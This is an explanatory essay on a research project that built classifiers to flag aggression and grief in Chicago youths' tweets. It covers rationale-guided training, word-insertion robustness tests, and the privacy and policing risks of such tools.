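Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 program and examined which words affected its decisions. They hid one word at a time, replacing it with a marker for an unknown word, and measured the change in the program's confidence that the tweet was aggressive:

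influence of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

If hiding "glock" lowered the confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, the influence of "glock" would be 0.3.

The program labelled 419 tweets as aggression. Curse words and words such as "dead" often influenced the label most, as one would expect. But "a" was among the top two words in at least 15 of the tweets, and "on" in at least 24. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the program relied heavily on such words more than 10% of the time.

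The researchers don't say how the program came to associate "on" with aggression. Each round of training included only about 210 aggression tweets, so some words would have been more common in them by chance. The program may also have picked up "on" from taunts about "smokin on" a dead rival. If so, it had learned only part of a real pattern and was applying it to tweets that had nothing to do with smoking or rivals.

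### Teaching the program which words matter

Zhong and colleagues wanted the program to rely on the same words that people do. Deleting "a" and "on" would have solved the problem only for those two words, so they asked domain experts to mark the smallest set of words that justified each aggression label. They call these words the rationale.

The new program was a neural network that reads a tweet word by word and then gives each word a share of its attention. The shares add up to 1, and words with larger shares have more effect on the decision. Normally a network learns these shares by itself. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty for ignoring the rationale:

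total error = classification error + 4 × attention error

If the experts marked two words, the target was a share of one half for each and zero for everything else. The attention error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's shares are from the target and is zero when they match. If the network gave each marked word 0.1, the error would be the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. Training reduces the total error, so it pushes attention towards the marked words.

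To check whether this worked, they counted how many words in a tweet influenced the program more than any word an expert had marked as a rationale. They call this count the rationale rank. If an expert marked "glock" and the program relied most on "a", then "on", then "glock", the rank would be 2. A rank of 0 means the program relied most on a word the expert had marked.

The average rank improved from 1.42 for the 2018 program to 0.86 for the new one, and the share of tweets with a rank of 0 rose from 54% to 69%. The same network without the rationales had an average rank of 1.73, so the improvement came from the experts' annotations, not the new design.

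The macro F-score rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%, although one of the two programs relied much more often than the other on words that no expert would accept as a reason. Zhong and colleagues' main lesson from this is that accuracy alone cannot show that a system is sound.

### How easy was it to fool?

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant words could fool the programs. They chose six words that were associated with aggression in the data but shouldn't affect the label, and inserted each one into existing tweets where it sounded most natural. For each word, they kept the 800 most natural results and counted how many times a program's label changed from non-aggressive to aggressive. The table gives averages over several training runs.

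| Inserted word | 2018 program | New network without rationales | New network with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 26.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| on | 36.0 | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| da ("the") | 8.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
| into | 21.7 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| of | 19.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| that | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |

The rationales reduced errors for all six words when the network was otherwise the same, but the new program did worse than the 2018 one on "da" and "that". Over all six words, wrong changes fell by a third. Zhong and colleagues say they "drastically" reduced bias, which seems too strong for this test. They also tried 12 other words and symbols, and the new program did better than the 2018 one on eight and worse on four, though most differences were small.

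The inserted words sometimes made a tweet sound odd. The experts rated seven of 18 altered tweets natural, eight awkward and three nonsensical, while they rated 14 of 18 real tweets natural. So the test may exaggerate how often such errors would happen with real posts. But Zhong and colleagues point out that even a 1% error rate would affect tens of thousands of tweets if a program classified millions, and this test covers only a few words.

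They also found some support for the 2018 program. Its interaction feature added more to the aggression score when experts had based the label on a mention or a retweet, so at least that feature seems to have worked as intended.

The rationale rank also has limits. The experts had instructions to leave out words such as "on" and "basically", so a better rank partly means that the network had learned to ignore such words. That is reasonable, but a list of words doesn't capture an expert's full reasoning. In the post about people who demand the release of jailed friends without sending them money, the marked words include "goof" and "ass", but the experts considered it aggressive because the writer was accusing others of dishonesty. A program could get a perfect rank of 0 on that tweet by reacting to "goof", without any information about who was in jail or who had failed to send money.

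## Could a tool meant to help these young people expose them to harm?

It could, because police and prosecutors also read young people's posts and could use software meant for outreach workers to find threats and grief in them. In their 2020 paper on CASM, Patton, McKeown and four colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate system might also do more harm.

The team had reasons to build the tool anyway. Families want their children to be safe, outreach workers can't read every post, and someone who steps in early may prevent an arrest as well as a shooting. Soon after moving to Pennsylvania in 2022, Patton said in Clancy's interview *Dr. Desmond Upton Patton* that "young people can die based on what they say on social media."

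Frey and colleagues compare the project with Facebook's use of NLP to identify suicidal users and send them recommendations such as suicide hotlines. But Facebook's message went to the user, who could ignore it, whereas an alert from the Chicago program would go to somebody else, possibly without the young person ever learning of it.

### Why better accuracy could make things worse

The team's tolerance of false alarms makes sense only if nobody but outreach workers sees the alerts. Judging by the 2018 program's test results, about six in ten of its aggression flags would be wrong. An outreach worker would lose a few minutes to each false alarm, but police who acted on one might question a grieving teenager or list him as a gang member.

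A more accurate program would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would also be more useful to police. A small unit could use it to search a whole city's posts, and each correct flag could become evidence.

Sometimes the public would want police to use social media posts as evidence. In *Social Media Fuels Community Violence. Prevention Needs an Upgrade*, Abt, Patton and Richardson (2026) describe a feud between rappers in Jacksonville, Florida, that led to several deadly shootings. A court convicted one of the rappers of murder, and Instagram posts were key evidence in the investigation. But the project's aggression label also covers bragging and fear, which aren't crimes. Even a correct flag on such a post could help a prosecutor portray its writer as a gang member. Police and lawyers across the United States have already used posts by young Black and Latino people as proof of gang ties,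 according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

Police could also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct label. The team's premise was that aggression often follows grief, so a department that accepted this without question might treat mourners as suspects. Because "aggression" includes challenges to authority, police using the program could also flag people for criticising the police.

Police and prosecutors can misjudge people without any software. In 2012, New York police arrested Jelani Henry, a young Black man from Harlem, on two counts of attempted murder. Henry said he was friends with members of a local gang but took no part in their activities. He had no convictions, yet prosecutors called him a known member of a violent gang, citing his pictures and his "likes" on gang members' Facebook posts. He refused a plea deal and spent 19 months in jail on Rikers Island, nine of them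 in solitary confinement. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without explanation.

A text classifier would not have detected a "like", but the 2018 program also used records of who mentioned and retweeted whom. The researchers included these records to help the program interpret tweets, but police could use them to guess who belongs to which gang.

Expertise in reading posts can also protect people in court. According to the Social Work Podcast (2018), Patton has testified as an expert witness on social media, and a brief to the US Supreme Court cited him in *Elonis v. United States*, a case about interpreting online threats. That expertise came from people studying posts closely, which doesn't require an automatic alert.

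### Who was supposed to use it?

In 2016, Patton and colleagues intended to provide their tools to "government and community organizations" working to reduce gang violence. They didn't say which parts of government they meant, so this could include the police as well as a health department. In the same month, NPR Illinois (2016) described Patton's planned algorithm as one that would "monitor and identify" people, although the program the team built labelled tweets rather than people.

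A year later, Martineau reported that the team hoped to run the program on live Twitter and Facebook feeds, with Cure Violence handling the alerts. McKeown's comment in that article did not mention police.

In 2018, Frey and colleagues chose to share their data and methods with community organisations but not with law enforcement. One reason was that police practices such as social media surveillance led to disproportionate arrests and imprisonment of people of colour. The other was that residents deal with violence-prevention workers on the understanding that this won't lead to police intervention or arrest. If the researchers gave information to police, they could damage that trust and lose the partners who helped them find domain experts.

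Chang and colleagues, who included Patton and Frey, were less strict that same year. They would rely on violence-prevention organisations to decide "if and when to involve law enforcement". The two positions are compatible, since the researchers could refuse to work with police while still letting an outreach worker call the police when somebody was about to be shot. But a young person whose post reached the police would be no better off because an outreach worker, rather than a researcher, had passed it on. The argument about trust also applies most strongly to outreach workers. A rule limiting such calls to immediate danger would have helped, but neither paper sets one.

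New Public's *Can Machine Learning Break the Cycle of Violence?* reports that the SAFE Lab does not partner with police in any way. That covers the lab's own conduct but not what its partners do with an alert.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, partly funded the 2018 program. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the contract by number but don't say what it covered. The acknowledgement doesn't show that the military wanted this tool or had access to the tweets.

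### What do the safeguards protect?

Chang and colleagues list the risks of automatic detection as wrong labels, more police involvement and loss of privacy. The team adopted several safeguards, but all of them have gaps.

The researchers made most of the tweets they published unsearchable by changing the wording, but the new wording doesn't hide what they are about. The post about Jay and DMoney still links its writer to an alleged killing and to a friend whom police shot. If the researchers kept the real names of the dead, a detective who knew the neighbourhood might work out who wrote the post.

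The team also encrypted its collection. That protects the files from thieves, but a court could still order the university to decrypt them and hand them over. Annotators worked under an ethics agreement, which could not bind anyone outside the project.

Researchers who wanted the 2018 data had to sign a memorandum of understanding that stated their purpose and accepted the team's ethical guidelines. They would then receive tweet IDs, which one can use to retrieve the original posts and their authors' names from Twitter. The memorandum therefore protects users only if everyone who signs it follows its terms. Chang and colleagues also put the program's code online and published the annotators' 69 words for aggression and loss. Anyone with their own labelled tweets could train the same program without signing anything.

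The 2016 data had less protection. Columbia's online repository released the tweets with the social workers' labels. Frey and colleagues also left Barnes's tweets unchanged, though they altered everyone else's. Her death had made international news, so hiding her name might have achieved little. But naming her makes it easier to find the friends who wrote to her, many of whom may still be alive.

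The team collected the tweets without asking the people who wrote them for consent. Columbia's ethics board exempted the 2018 study because the posts were public. Such an exemption depends on how researchers obtained the data, and it doesn't mean the people in the data face no risk. Frey and colleagues note that contacting people in violent areas face to face can endanger them or the researchers. That is a good reason not to ask for consent in person, but the team could have asked by sending a message on Twitter.

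The data also included many more people than the 279 accounts the team followed. Chang and colleagues kept 35,656 users in their data, including anyone those accounts had mentioned or retweeted at least twice. Many were probably celebrities or people with no connection to gangs. In his 2018 talk at the National Academies, Patton described a collection of over two million tweets from about 9,000 people.

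Frey and colleagues write that the 279 users had suggested on Twitter that they had some connection to a gang, but warn that even people who say they belong to a gang may be posturing. Police could still treat the collection as a list of gang members.

### Does it help to look for people "impacted by" violence?

In *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications* (2023), Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra reused the open 2016 data. They wanted to find people who might need counselling, mediation or training, without deciding who belonged to a gang.

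They show how easily that decision can go wrong. One user's profile had photographs of somebody beside stacks of money and a picture captioned with the name of the Bloods, a well-known gang. But a list of gangs in the user's likely location didn't include the Bloods. The captions also expressed a longing to see the person in the photographs again, so that person may not have been the user.

Murthy and his co-authors instead looked for people "impacted by" gang violence, meaning those with a personal relationship to somebody involved in it. They started with Barnes and Lamanta Reese, another Chicago teenager, who died in 2017. They collected the tweets of five people who often interacted with Barnes and five who often interacted with Reese. They counted every one of these tweets as an example of someone in need, whatever it said, and used about 48,000 random tweets from Chicago as the comparison.

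Murthy and colleagues chose people without known criminal records and argue that this prevents anyone from using the program's predictions as a sign of criminality. That is too optimistic, because the program learned from the friends of two gang-affiliated teenagers, and Henry's case shows that prosecutors can use a friendship against someone. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that any public association with gangs could affect how police treat someone, or make that person a target. The new wording is kinder and a better basis for offering help, but it doesn't limit who can use the results.

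The program may also have learned more about how these young people write than about what they need. In one version, the words that most influenced its predictions were also more common in tweets likely to be in African American English, so such a program could flag someone for their dialect.

The researchers also flagged every tweet that contained any of the Columbia annotators' 69 words. In their main test, only 8% of those flags were right. Random flagging would have done about as well, since roughly 8% of the tweets came from the people they were looking for.

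Their preferred program did much better, but its precision depended heavily on the test. When they held back one user at a time for testing, 48% of its flags were right and it found 32% of that user's tweets. When they trained it on Barnes's contacts and tested it on Reese's, or vice versa, 93% of its flags were right and it found 20% of the tweets.

The 93% makes the program look safer than it would be in practice. By a rough count, nearly a fifth of the tweets in that test came from people the program was supposed to find, and in a whole city the share would be far smaller. If the share were one in a thousand and the program made errors at the same rates, it would find 200 of the 1,000 relevant tweets in every million and wrongly flag about 3,400 others. Only about 6% of its flags would be right. A counsellor might accept that many false alarms, but they would link thousands of tweets by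 other people to gang violence.

### Police monitoring since 2020

In 2020, Chicago Mayor Lori Lightfoot announced a 20-person police unit to review public social media posts around the clock. Patton warned in KUNC's *Police Monitoring of Social Media Sparks Concerns in Black and Brown Communities* (2020) that such monitoring especially affects Black and Latino communities.

Patton has compared police monitoring of social media since 2017 to stop and frisk, the New York police practice of stopping pedestrians, most often Black and Latino, to question and search them. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the city's use of the practice was unconstitutional. In *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media*, Patton, Darkwa and Anguiano (2021) argue that a virtual version has emerged as police departments invest heavily in surveillance. People know when an officer stops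 them in the street, but they may never find out that one has read their posts. Frey and colleagues note that New York police monitored children as young as ten online, apparently with no official duty to tell their parents.

The Chicago unit worked with public posts, so it didn't need the Columbia team's data. Abandoning the classifier would not have stopped this kind of monitoring, but publishing a better method could make it faster.

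Patton told Clancy that police became more interested in his work as his career advanced. At events with many police, he found that nobody wanted to discuss prevention and the question was always "How do we catch the criminal?" He also said that digital policing tracks Black and brown boys for years, yet missed two white men who had posted racist manifestos before committing mass murder.

Some people who hear Patton's talks tell him not to do the work at all, because "It's Big Brother." Others want to use every available tool to "get everyone". Patton wants a "middle road", with researchers working alongside communities and taking fairness and accountability seriously. This is sensible advice for anyone building such a tool, but it doesn't address the worry that someone else could copy the tool. Stuart's method of tracking surges of grief across a neighbourhood goes further toward addressing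 that worry, because it doesn't require a program to flag individuals.

### Was the tool ever used?

The team's papers report tests on stored tweets, and none describes an outreach group using the program. In 2018, Frey and colleagues still called it a prototype, and Chang and colleagues wrote that they planned to develop applications with people from the community. Tests on stored tweets can't show whether an alert would prevent a shooting or lead to an arrest.

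Patton has since rejected the project's early interest in prediction, telling Clancy that using social media to predict violence was "the wrong direction". He once believed that "the positive intentions were stronger than the negative impacts", but now thinks he was mistaken. He has also dropped the term "internet banging" because it blames individuals and ignores racism and the responsibility of social media companies.

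Patton still uses AI to study how young people communicate online about gun violence and grief, according to Penn Today's *Developing new interventions to combat youth violence* (2025), but he now studies joy as well. In Navaroli (2025), *Through to Thriving*, he says he noticed young people using jokes and memes to calm their friends down. Microsoft funded his project to build a platform that helps young people of colour find joy on social media. The Chicago classifier would probably have labelled a calming joke "other" and filtered it out, although an outreach worker might want to know that a friend had already stepped in.

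In their 2026 article, Patton and his co-authors call for "ethical early warning systems centered on de-escalation", in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). They also want clear standards for telling credible threats from protected speech. This seems close to the original project, since an early warning is a kind of prediction. Patton may mean warnings about escalating arguments rather than about people who might commit crimes, but police could still use such warnings to identify the people arguing.

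Representatives of the New York and Baltimore police and of the violence-prevention group Chicago CRED were among the nearly 70 people who attended a symposium on social media and gun violence, according to Davis Vanguard's *Symposium Explores Social Media's Role in Community Violence* (2026). Patton co-wrote a white paper that grew out of the symposium (Abt, Magori and colleagues, 2026).

Attending an event with police is very different from giving them data. The University of Maryland's *VRC Publishes Paper Concerning Social Media’s Connection to Community Violence* reports that police at the event described their own programs for spotting violence on social media and helping investigations. The police and the researchers also urged caution, because some posts that seem violent are only a performance and others may be a way to grieve.
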